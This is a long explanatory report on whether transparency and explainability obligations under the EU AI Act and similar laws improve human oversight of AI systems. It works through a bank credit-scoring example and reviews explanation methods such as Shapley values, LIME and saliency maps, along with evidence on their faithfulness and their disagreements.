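# Whether transparency and explainability obligations improve oversight of AI systems

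## What do the rules require, and what would better oversight mean?

Transparency obligations are legal duties to disclose facts about an AI system or to explain its outputs. Over the past decade, legislators in the European Union, South Korea and parts of the United States have adopted many of them for similar reasons. AI systems make mistakes, and many work in ways that nobody can follow by looking inside. Legislators expect that people who know more about a system will notice and correct more of its mistakes. The European Commission makes an argument about fairness in *AI Act*, its introduction to the EU's general AI law of that name. It says that often nobody can find out why a system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether the system put someone at an unfair disadvantage.

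Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company. The system takes an applicant's income and payment record and returns a score. A loan officer reads the score and approves or rejects the loan. The software company is the system's developer (EU law calls it the "provider"), the bank is its deployer, and the applicant is the affected person. The loan officer is the overseer if the bank has assigned her human oversight, which means watching how the system performs, judging its outputs and stepping in when something looks wrong.

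Four parties might receive information about this system, and they need different things. The loan officer needs to know whether to trust this score for this applicant. The regulator needs to know whether the system works and whether it disadvantages some groups. The public, here mostly journalists and consumer organisations, may want to know whether the bank uses such a system at all. The rejected applicant wants to know why she got no loan and whether an error in her file was the reason. A table of error rates by age group would help the regulator but be almost useless to her. She would benefit from being told that her debts are too high for her income, though that would be of almost no use to the regulator.

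### Four kinds of obligation

The lightest duty is notice, which means telling people that AI is involved. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out several duties of this kind. Developers of conversational systems must make sure people learn, from the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Developers of generative systems must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. Deployers must label deepfakes and tell people when an emotion recognition system is observing them, though they need not disclose the system's purpose.

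Under Article 50, a loan applicant must be told if the bank uses a chatbot to take her application. She need not be told about the scoring model that rates her, because the article doesn't cover systems that run only in the background. That duty comes from Article 26, which, in the European Commission's text, requires deployers of certain high-risk systems to tell people that such a system makes or assists decisions about them. The law's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the notice should cover the system's purpose, the type of decision and the person's right to an explanation.

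The AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, the category that carries its heaviest duties short of a ban. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, includes scores that support decisions on consumer credit and mortgages but excludes tools that only help applicants fill in the form.

Documentation is a heavier duty and is meant for professionals. Under Article 13 in the European Commission's text, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions for use. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its measured and expected accuracy, the circumstances that might lower that accuracy, the known risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the measures for human oversight. Some of the items that would matter most to a loan officer are conditional.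 The developer must report performance for particular groups of people "when appropriate" and describe the system's capacity to explain its output "where applicable". A scoring system that gives no reasons for individual scores does not seem to breach the article, provided the bank can still interpret the scores properly.

Regulators can get the same material by another route. Since the amendments of July 2026, a public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, can ask the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for AI products) for a system's documentation, and that authority can obtain it from the developer or the bank. The bank must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and monitor its performance, although a bank that already follows the internal governance rules of financial services law counts as having met the monitoring duty.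 VDE, a German engineering association, points out that banks using AI to check creditworthiness must also assess its impact on fundamental rights.

Public reporting makes information available to anyone. The AI Act sets up an EU database of high-risk systems, and public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is not registered there. Other legislators have relied much more heavily on publication. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the results of bias audits of their hiring software, and several newer laws require developers of the most capable AI models to publish their safety plans.

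The last kind is the explanation of an individual decision. In the European Commission's text, Article 86 gives people a right to one when a deployer has made a decision about them based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The rejected applicant could demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the bank, but the bank has to explain only the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A letter saying that the bank relied mostly on an automated score, and that it rejects scores below a certain threshold, might arguably satisfy the wording without explaining why this applicant scored low. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy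 law, contains its own version.

South Korea puts most of these duties in one statute, the AI Basic Act, which has been in force since 22 January 2026 and classes loan screening as a "high-impact" use of AI. Companies that offer products or services based on high-impact or generative AI must tell users so in advance. For high-impact systems, they must also arrange human supervision, keep records of their safety measures and be ready to explain the result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the training data. The duty to explain applies only as far as is technically feasible. This limit is sensible, because companies cannot give an explanation that does not exist, but it weakens the duty for the systems that are hardest to understand, which are the ones that prompted the rules. The government has also promised not to collect fines for at least the first year.

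### Which duties apply today

Fewer duties apply in Europe than the text of the AI Act suggests. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026, a few days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The dates below now apply to the bank.

| Duty | Who would get the information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | An applicant using the bank's chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
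| Marking AI-generated content (Article 50) | Anyone who comes across the content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | The bank | 2 December 2027 |
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | The loan officer | 2 December 2027 |
| Telling people that a high-risk system helps decide their case (Article 26) | The applicant | 2 December 2027 |
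| Explaining an individual decision (Article 86) | The rejected applicant | 2 August 2026, on paper |

High-risk systems that form part of regulated products have until 2 August 2028 to comply. The legislators said they delayed the rules because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still drafting the rest.

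The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally existed since August, because the postponement does not mention the chapter that contains it. But the right covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and legislators postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. An applicant who invoked Article 86 today would probably be told that no system yet counts as high-risk, though a court might disagree.

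The AI Act also exempts high-risk systems that developers put on the market before the new dates, unless the design later changes significantly. The Act's outright prohibitions still apply to these systems, and those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A bank that installs its scoring system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as it keeps the system. Read literally, the exemption also removes the applicant's right under Article 86.

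The same regulation also weakened the duty to train staff in AI. The original Act required developers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient grasp of AI. They must now "take measures to support" it, but need not guarantee any particular level of AI literacy in any individual. This matters for transparency because staff must be able to follow instructions to benefit from them.

No European bank has yet had to comply with Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act, so no one has measured what happens when banks do. For now, the evidence has to come from experiments with overseers and from older or narrower disclosure laws that have been in force for some years.

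### What effective oversight takes

Whether transparency improves oversight depends on what good oversight is, and most laws leave that vague. The interdisciplinary paper *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers the most usable definition. It starts from the premise that a person oversees a system mainly to reduce risk, and it sets out four conditions that person must meet to do so reliably.

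The overseer needs causal power, meaning that something she can do would make a relevant difference. The loan officer, for example, might be able to set a score aside and decide for herself. A button that does nothing doesn't give her causal power, and neither does a procedure in which superiors routinely ignore her objections. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". She also needs epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough to do the job, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are open to her and what each would lead to. She needs self-control, meaning that she can choose a course of action and carry it through, which an exhausted or distracted person cannot do. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who watches over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a task so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Finally, she needs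 fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues add that the first three conditions together are sufficient for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. This implies that a bank that names a loan officer as overseer but gives her no real power to depart from the score gains no protection against errors, only someone to blame for them who wouldn't deserve it.

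Transparency is relevant to one of the four conditions, epistemic access, and Sterz and colleagues say only that explainability and transparency measures could "arguably" be one way to improve it. The officer can't learn from an explanation of a score what will happen if she overrides it, or which applicants the bank has a legal duty to protect. Even a good explanation doesn't give her authority, time, attention or motive.

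*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, describes several cases from public administration. In one, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the formal right to change a classification, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The way the software presented its results made matters worse, so better information might have helped a little, but it would not have let advisers change classifications when their managers forbade it.

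Oversight can also fail unnoticed when reviewers aren't intent on catching errors. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer matched welfare recipients' reported income against tax records and generated debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but their targets rewarded the number of notices, and many staff passed them on without proper review.

In a study summarised by the EDPS, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, some from a system without that design, and some received no recommendations. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An explanation seems unlikely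 to have helped people who were not looking for unfairness.

The AI Act requires more than information. Under Article 14, in the European Commission's text, developers must build high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Together these provisions cover causal power and much of epistemic access. The Act does less for self-control. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's recommendations, but a person can know about a bias and still have it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also find that the Act divides responsibility for reducing this bias unevenly between developers and deployers.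 Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 addresses overseers' intentions.

### What would count as better

Suppose the bank adds explanations to its scores. Even if the loan officer then catches more of the system's mistakes, oversight may not have improved, because she may also overrule more correct scores. In an invented example, the system misjudges 100 of 1,000 applications. Without explanations, the officer overrules 30 of the wrong scores and, by mistake, 20 of the right ones. That leaves 70 + 20 = 90 wrong decisions, slightly fewer than the 100 the system would have made alone. With explanations, she becomes more critical and overrules 40 wrong scores but also 60 right ones. The bank then makes 60 + 60 = 120 wrong decisions, more than if it had relied on the system alone.

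Things can also go wrong in the other direction, where the harm is harder to see. Suppose the explanations make the officer more trusting, so that she overrules only 10 of the wrong scores and none of the right ones. The total number of errors is 90 + 0 = 90, so accuracy is the same as it was without explanations. But 20 more of the system's mistakes now get past her. That is worse than it looks if those mistakes fall mainly on one group of applicants, because a machine repeats the same error across thousands of files, while individual officers' mistakes are more scattered.

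A fair test of whether explanations improve oversight needs, at least, to compare overseers who have the explanation with those who don't, and to compare the overseer with the system working alone. It also needs to count overrides of right and wrong outputs separately. This is hard in lending because the bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it can't tell which rejections were mistakes.

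### From obligation to outcome

Transparency obligations improve decisions only indirectly. Legislators may want better decisions about loans, for example, but they require a document, a notice or an explanation. For that requirement to work, the organisation must comply and give true information, the information must reach someone who understands it and is able and willing to act on it, and that action must improve the outcome.

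At the bank, this would mean that the software company states in its instructions that the system is less accurate for applicants with short credit histories, and that the statement is correct. The statement would have to get from the bank's legal department to the loan officer, and she would have to understand what it implies for the application in front of her. She would also need the authority to set the score aside, and would have to do so. Finally, her own judgement of the applicant would have to be better than the score, which it may not be even if she is right to distrust the score.

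A chain of this sort is more likely to fail than any one of its links. If each link held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold in about one case in three. Real links are not independent (a bank that takes compliance seriously probably also trains its staff), so this figure is only a rough guide.

The chain from disclosure to correction differs for each recipient. A regulator who reads the same documentation as a loan officer has far more power, but is further from the system's daily use and rarely sees a problem in time to help an individual applicant. The applicant has the strongest motive to find a mistake, but usually has the least expertise and no power beyond the right to complain. Publication may also help even if nobody reads it, because a developer who knows that its error rates will become public may fix the system first.

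Any link can break while the others hold, so success at one proves little about the rest. A survey showing that most companies publish the required report is evidence about the first link only. An experiment in which people say they understand a system better is evidence about part of the third. Each link needs to be tested separately, and the evidence on them is very uneven.

### The dispute

People in this debate disagree about how much an explanation helps the person who has to oversee the system, though few of them think secrecy helps.

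The AI Act treats explainability as an aid to oversight. Article 14 lists tools for interpreting a system's output among the things that enable a person to oversee the system, along with the power to override it. Consumer organisations take a similar view of explanations for people affected by a decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the European umbrella group that campaigned for Article 86, argues that consumers cannot challenge a decision if they cannot see why it went against them, and that deployers then risk operating without adequate scrutiny.

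Many specialists agree that overseers need explanations. In 2025 *MIT Sloan Management Review* and the consulting firm BCG asked their panel of AI experts whether effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability. Most said it does not. They argued that an overseer who cannot see the grounds for a recommendation has little to judge it by and will end up rubber-stamping it. Even some sceptics about human oversight reason this way. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an expert who complained that too many people see oversight as "a panacea" gave as one reason that it is not always clear how models arrive at their results. If so, making this clearer would address part of the problem.

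The EDPS disagrees, at least in part. Its 2025 paper lists several flawed assumptions about human oversight, including that transparency and explainable AI improve it. It gives three reasons. Explanations can help people understand how a system works in general, but they do not necessarily reveal when the system has met a case it cannot handle, which is when oversight matters most. Because explanation tools mostly clarify routine decisions, they can give users false confidence in the unusual ones. And an explanation that sounds coherent can make a flawed or biased model seem legitimate.

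The EDPS's example is a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short written cases. Some cases included a recommendation from a machine-learning system, with various forms of explanation. When the recommendation was wrong and the explanation gave little detail but was easy to understand, the clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often. The EDPS concludes that simple explanations may encourage overreliance, meaning the acceptance of wrong AI outputs. The experiment is suggestive but incomplete evidence for that claim. A wrong recommendation can mislead people even without an explanation, so the experiment counts against explanations only to the extent that clinicians did worse with one than with the recommendation alone. The EDPS's summary does not give that comparison.

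The EDPS does not reject explanations altogether, either. It writes that the assumption "can sometimes be misleading", but in the same paper it recommends that automated systems give a clear rationale for their decisions so that operators can check whether the logic is sound. It also cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots struggled to override an automatic control system partly because they knew too little about it. On the EDPS's own evidence, too little information can ruin oversight, and some kinds of explanation can also damage it.

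The two sides therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both accept that an overseer needs to know something about the system, and neither thinks that knowledge is enough. They disagree about the hard case, in which the loan officer sees a wrong score with a plausible reason printed next to it. If the reason helps her see that the score is wrong, the legislators' premise holds in the case that matters. If it makes the score more convincing, the obligation to provide it has made her a worse overseer.

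## How are a model's decisions explained, and are the explanations true?

A reason printed next to a score can help a loan officer only if it relates to how the system arrived at the score. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how closely an explanation reflects what determined the output. A score can be wrong even when its explanation is faithful. If the model puts far too much weight on postcode, a faithful explanation would show this, and the officer could act on it. An unfaithful one might name the applicant's debts instead, giving her no reason to object.

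### Reading a model and explaining one

Some models come with their explanation built in. Suppose the bank used a scorecard that gives up to 30 points for a clean payment record, 25 for low debts, 20 for a long credit history and 10 for a stable address, and that it lends to anyone with 60 points. An applicant with a missed payment gets 10 points for her payment record, none for her debts and full marks for the rest, which makes 40. Anyone who can add can see where the other 45 points went. This is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough in form that a person can follow how inputs become outputs. Its explanation can't be unfaithful, because the explanation is the model. (Whether such models predict less accurately is a separate matter.)

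With a model that combines 500 decision trees, however, the officer could print out every number in it and still not know why an applicant scored 60. For black-box models like this one, developers usually use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the model has produced its output. Many of these methods only need to run the model repeatedly on altered inputs, so they work on almost any model, and the developer can keep its workings secret. But a post-hoc explanation is a much simpler account of the model and is not guaranteed to match it.

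### Shapley values

The most common post-hoc explanations are feature attributions, which give each input, or "feature", a number for how much it raised or lowered this particular score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known method, SHAP. It builds on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players and the score as their winnings.

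Suppose the bank's black-box model uses only income and postcode, and the bank lends to applicants who score at least 65. The applicant scored 60, and the average applicant scores 50. To isolate the effect of her income, the software keeps her income, replaces her postcode with other applicants' postcodes one at a time, runs the model each time and averages the scores. The average is 62. When the software instead keeps her postcode and replaces her income, the average is 44.

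Shapley's rule calculates how much her income contributed by averaging its effect over all possible orders of revealing the inputs. If the software reveals income first, the score goes from 50 to 62, a gain of 12. If it reveals income after postcode, the score goes from 44 to 60, a gain of 16. Income therefore contributes (12 + 16) / 2 = +14. Postcode lowers the score by 6 if it comes first and by 2 if it comes second, so it contributes −4. The two contributions add up to +10, the gap between her score of 60 and the average of 50.

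For any number of features *n*, the contribution of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the average score when only the features in *S* are known. The bracket is what *i* adds to that group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, both fractions are one half, as in the example. With 20 features there are more than a million groups, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample.

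### Compared with whom?

The calculation began with the average of all applicants. The bank could just as well compare the applicant with the people it approved, since she presumably wants to know why she isn't one of them. The model and her score would stay the same, but the other numbers in the explanation would change.

| What the software knows about her | Average score, compared with all applicants | Average score, compared with approved applicants |
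|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 70 |
| Income only | 62 | 66 |
| Postcode only | 44 | 60 |
| Both | 60 | 60 |
| **Contribution of income** | **+14** | **−2** |
| **Contribution of postcode** | **−4** | **−8** |

In the first comparison, her income influenced the score most, and it helped her. In the second, her postcode influenced the score most, and her income counted slightly against her. Both columns are correct answers to different questions, so a bank that had to name the main element of its decision could name either income or postcode. A letter listing the points against her would mention income only if it used the second comparison.

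*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets Shapley values as explaining why a model gave an applicant a particular score rather than the average one, and adds that there may be no possible applicant who would get the average score. *The Explanation Game* (2019) attributes the differences between existing Shapley methods to their different comparison groups, and proposes that the person who receives the explanation should choose the group.

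The rules seldom specify which comparison group an explanation should use. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act requires the "main elements of the decision" and names no comparison group. US law is older and more detailed. Since the 1970s, lenders have had to tell rejected applicants the "principal reasons", and the CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, requires that these accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, which amounts to a legal requirement for faithfulness. But *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that the official commentary offers two sample methods and requires neither. A lender may list the factors on which the applicant scored lowest relative to people at or just above the passing score, or relative to all applicants.

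Scorecards have this problem too. Compared with full marks, the scorecard applicant lost the most points on her debts (25, against 20 for the missed payment). But suppose she is compared with people who just passed, and they average 10 points on debts and 28 on payment record. She is then 10 points behind on debts and 18 behind on payment record, so the missed payment becomes the main reason. An interpretable model shows how the score was calculated, but someone still has to decide which factor to call the reason.

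Averaging over all orders, as Shapley values do, is also a choice. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that uses Shapley values to write rejection letters. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed it, and the bank later sought a patent for it. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley's rule assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a letter with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either her credit history or her credit use would lower her score by the full 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the bank had recorded her credit use wrongly, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

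No better rule is obvious. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one doesn't remove the penalty, so a method that measured only the effect of fixing one problem at a time would attribute the penalty to neither.

### LIME, saliency maps and examples

LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, starts from the idea that even a very crooked surface looks flat from close up. The software invents, say, 5,000 applicants who differ a little from the real one and runs them all through the model. It gives each invented applicant a weight that shrinks with distance from the real one. Then it fits a simple linear formula, in effect a small scorecard, that reproduces the model's scores for this neighbourhood as well as it can. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, write this last step as

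$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \sum_i \pi_i\,\bigl(f(z_i) - w^\top z_i\bigr)^2 + \lVert w \rVert_1, \qquad \pi_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *f(zᵢ)* is the model's output for invented applicant *zᵢ*, *dᵢ* is her distance from the real applicant, and *w* holds the points in the small scorecard. The last term of the sum pushes unimportant points towards zero, to keep the scorecard short. The features with the largest points are the explanation.

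Someone has to choose σ, the setting that fixes the size of the neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood is too wide, a straight line fits badly. If it is narrow and the applicant is far from the approval threshold, all her invented neighbours get the same decision and the explanation is uninformative. To avoid this, Yadav and colleagues first search for the nearest point at which the decision flips, then explain the model there. That explanation may well be more useful, but it applies to a different applicant.

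For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that mattered most. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. One variant, integrated gradients, adds up these gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Another, Grad-CAM, works on a late layer of the network, so it highlights whole regions.

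Example-based explanations show cases instead of features. The officer might see the three past applicants whom the model treats as most similar to this one, and whether they repaid. People find cases easy to reason about, but the officer may assume that the model grouped these people for the reasons that strike her, and it may have used others. (Counterfactual explanations, which state what change would have got the applicant the loan, matter most to people who want to challenge a decision.)

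### Testing explanations

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it has to look different once that learning is gone. In a well-known test of this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced what image-recognition networks had learned with random numbers, layer by layer. In a separate test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could memorise them but did no better than guessing on new images.

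When Adebayo and colleagues scrambled parts of the network, plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same however much was scrambled. Integrated gradients produced the most misleading maps, because their values no longer correlated with the originals but a person could still make out the bird. Some of the maps were strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model. An overseer who finds a map sensible because it outlines the bird may therefore be seeing the edges in the photograph rather than evidence of how the model made its decision.

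Passing this check shows that an explanation depends on the model, but the explanation may still describe the model badly. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with small networks built by hand, so that the right attributions are known. Each network shows one kind of behaviour. In some, one feature cancels another, as when a normal temperature is reassuring unless the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. In others, features interact, as when the weight given to an applicant's salary depends on their age. The table gives the average squared error of four methods, where zero is perfect.

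| What the network does | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up weighted features | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Lets one feature cancel another | 0.055 | 0.470 | 0.179 | 0.175 |
| Lets features interact | 0.073 | 0.128 | 0.099 | 0.000 |
| Requires all conditions to hold (logical AND) | 0.010 | 0.355 | 0.064 | 0.000 |

All four methods are perfect on the network that is really a scorecard, which needs no explanation. None is reliable on all the others. The gap between 0.010 and 0.355 is probably estimation error, because Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP estimate the same quantity. It probably doesn't come from the way Lee and colleagues computed the right answers, which was to compare each feature with a baseline, usually zero. They also found that a widely used software library applied one step of another method, DeepLIFT, in the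 wrong place. Its error on one test was 62.9 with the default settings and zero with the correct ones. A bank using the library in good faith would have had no way of noticing the mistake.

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a decision by a bank's real model, so researchers test explanations by removing features. If an explanation is accurate, removing the features it names should change the score a lot (comprehensiveness), and keeping only those features should leave the score about the same (sufficiency). An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a model rejects anyone with either a bankruptcy or a recent default, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy is sufficient, because the bankruptcy alone would get her rejected, but it is not comprehensive, because she would still be rejected without it. Shanklin and colleagues prove that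 these two criteria and a third common one can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

"Removing" a feature also means replacing it with something, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods in such tests depends heavily on the replacement. Checking that the contributions add up to the score does not help either. Both columns of the loan example would pass this check, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods that guarantee the sum pass it trivially.

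With those cautions, the 2026 benchmarks suggest that attributions are informative, but to very different degrees. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) compares LIME and SHAP with attributions drawn at random. In one test, LIME and SHAP both scored 0.79 for faithfulness, against 0.58 for the random attributions. In another, SHAP scored 0.62 and the random attributions 0.56, with overlapping margins of error. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a score on which random attributions get about zero. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on Californian house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine ratings. The same tool can be fairly informative for one model and close to useless for another, and a loan officer looking at its output has no way of telling which is the case.

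Stable explanations are not necessarily true. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found that LIME was the most robust of three methods but had low faithfulness, while KernelSHAP was the least robust. Even a method that finds the right features can be wrong about whether they raise or lower the model's output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered 116 internal features of a language model and compared the effects with SHAP's attributions. The sizes of the effects correlated moderately with the attributions (0.26), but the directions did not (−0.05, indistinguishable from zero). Loan models are much simpler than language models, so the result may not apply to them. If it did, the loan officer would learn that income mattered but not whether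 it counted for or against the applicant.

### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Nearly all routinely ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 said the methods often disagreed. One had seen a loan rejection where, according to one method, a bankruptcy counted towards the rejection and, according to another, it counted against it.

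Krishna and colleagues then measured how much six explanation methods disagreed on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly reverse order. Disagreement was generally worse on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, which has 20 features. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. Agreement varied most on images. LIME and KernelSHAP, which score patches of an image, correlated at 0.90, while integrated gradients and another gradient method, which score single pixels, correlated at 0.001.

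LIME and SHAP can disagree and both be right, like the two columns of the loan table, because LIME measures what small changes would do and SHAP measures a difference from other people. But how people handle the disagreement matters. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the responses amounted to an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or to not knowing. These practitioners were specialists who could see both explanations. A loan officer would normally see only one, and wouldn't learn that another method would have given her a different reason.

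*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree. This would spare practitioners some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. A bank that trained for agreement would mainly be removing a sign that its explanations may be wrong.

### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) accept that post-hoc explanations are useful when everyone shares a goal, but argue that they are useless or harmful when the two sides have opposed interests. A developer looking for a bug wants the truth about the model, for example, but a bank that has rejected an applicant who might sue may not want her to have it.

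They start with why people want explanations. Someone who applies to a bank wants to know whether she can trust its decision, to contest it, or to do better next time, and a false explanation doesn't help with any of these. But a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, only different things that could be measured about it, and the bank chooses which. It picks the method, the settings, the comparison data and the model itself. Each of these choices can change the explanation, even though each may be defensible.

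Bordt and colleagues show how much choice this leaves over the explanation. In a simple example with two groups of people, switching the comparison data from everyone to one group moved almost all the attribution from one feature to the other. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same model trained on random labels. So the bank can choose a convenient explanation without saying anything false. Explanations can also be designed to hide what a model uses.

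To check the explanations, a regulator would at least have to run the model on her own cases. Bordt and colleagues argue that she would then no longer need the explanations, because she could test directly whether the model treats similar men and women differently. They conclude that society should require interpretable models if it won't allow the bank this much discretion, though they acknowledge that they know of no research on how such models perform when the explainer is hostile.

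This argument is strong against the applicant's right to an explanation but much weaker against explanations for overseers. The bank has little reason to mislead the loan officer, because both lose money on bad loans. The software company that sold the system has more reason to mislead her, because it would like the scores to look sensible. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes further than Bordt and colleagues and calls post-hoc methods "structurally incapable" of supporting a challenge to a decision. That seems too strong, because an applicant who has never been bankrupt can dispute a letter that cites a bankruptcy, however crude the method behind it.

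Cryptography can stop a bank from using one model to make decisions and a more acceptable one to explain them. In the system that Yadav and colleagues built, the bank first commits to one model, which it can't change later and outsiders can't read. With each explanation, it then sends a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed explanation method on that model. In their tests on neural networks with standard LIME, producing a proof took at most a minute and a half, and checking it took about a tenth of a second. The proof doesn't show that the agreed method was a good one or that LIME's account of the model is faithful.

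Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that it would usually fail if applicants instead pooled their letters and looked for contradictions. A local explanation covers only people very similar to the applicant, so checking it requires letters from several such people. If each explanation covered one applicant in a million, and a consumer group had collected 10,000 letters, any one explanation would have only about a 1% chance of covering anybody else in the collection, so the group could check hardly any of them. In practice, an explanation can cover an even smaller share of applicants when the model uses many features. The proof applies to methods like LIME but not to Shapley values, which don't clearly define which people an explanation covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that only an auditor with access to the model itself could check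 the explanations, and Bordt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion.

Shanklin and colleagues reply that the choices are less arbitrary than they look once an explanation has a definite purpose. A rejection letter is meant to tell an applicant why she didn't qualify and to help her find errors or improve. This favours comparing her with people close to the approval line. The Wells Fargo researchers' example used a considerably better-off profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every factor, though their procedure would allow the closer comparison. A definite purpose still doesn't settle how to divide the blame between interacting factors.

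Purpose narrows the choice only if someone other than the bank applies it. A regulator could fix the comparison group and the method in advance, and an inspector or a cryptographic proof could confirm that the bank had used them. But the bank would still choose the model, and two models that make mostly the same decisions can produce different explanations for the same decision, as Bordt and colleagues found with the diabetes data.

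## Do explanations help people catch an AI system's mistakes?

Most experiments on explanations measure joint accuracy, the share of decisions people get right after seeing the AI's output. But an overseer's main job is to catch the AI's mistakes, and she can get worse at that while joint accuracy goes up.

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and each case has only two possible answers, so rejecting the AI's output always reverses it. An overseer who accepts 90% of the right outputs and 60% of the wrong ones gets 72 + 8 = 80 cases right and catches 8 of the AI's 20 mistakes. If explanations make her more trusting, and she accepts 95% of the right outputs and 75% of the wrong ones, she gets 76 + 5 = 81 cases right but catches only 5 mistakes. A researcher who measured only accuracy would report a small improvement and miss the drop in mistakes caught.

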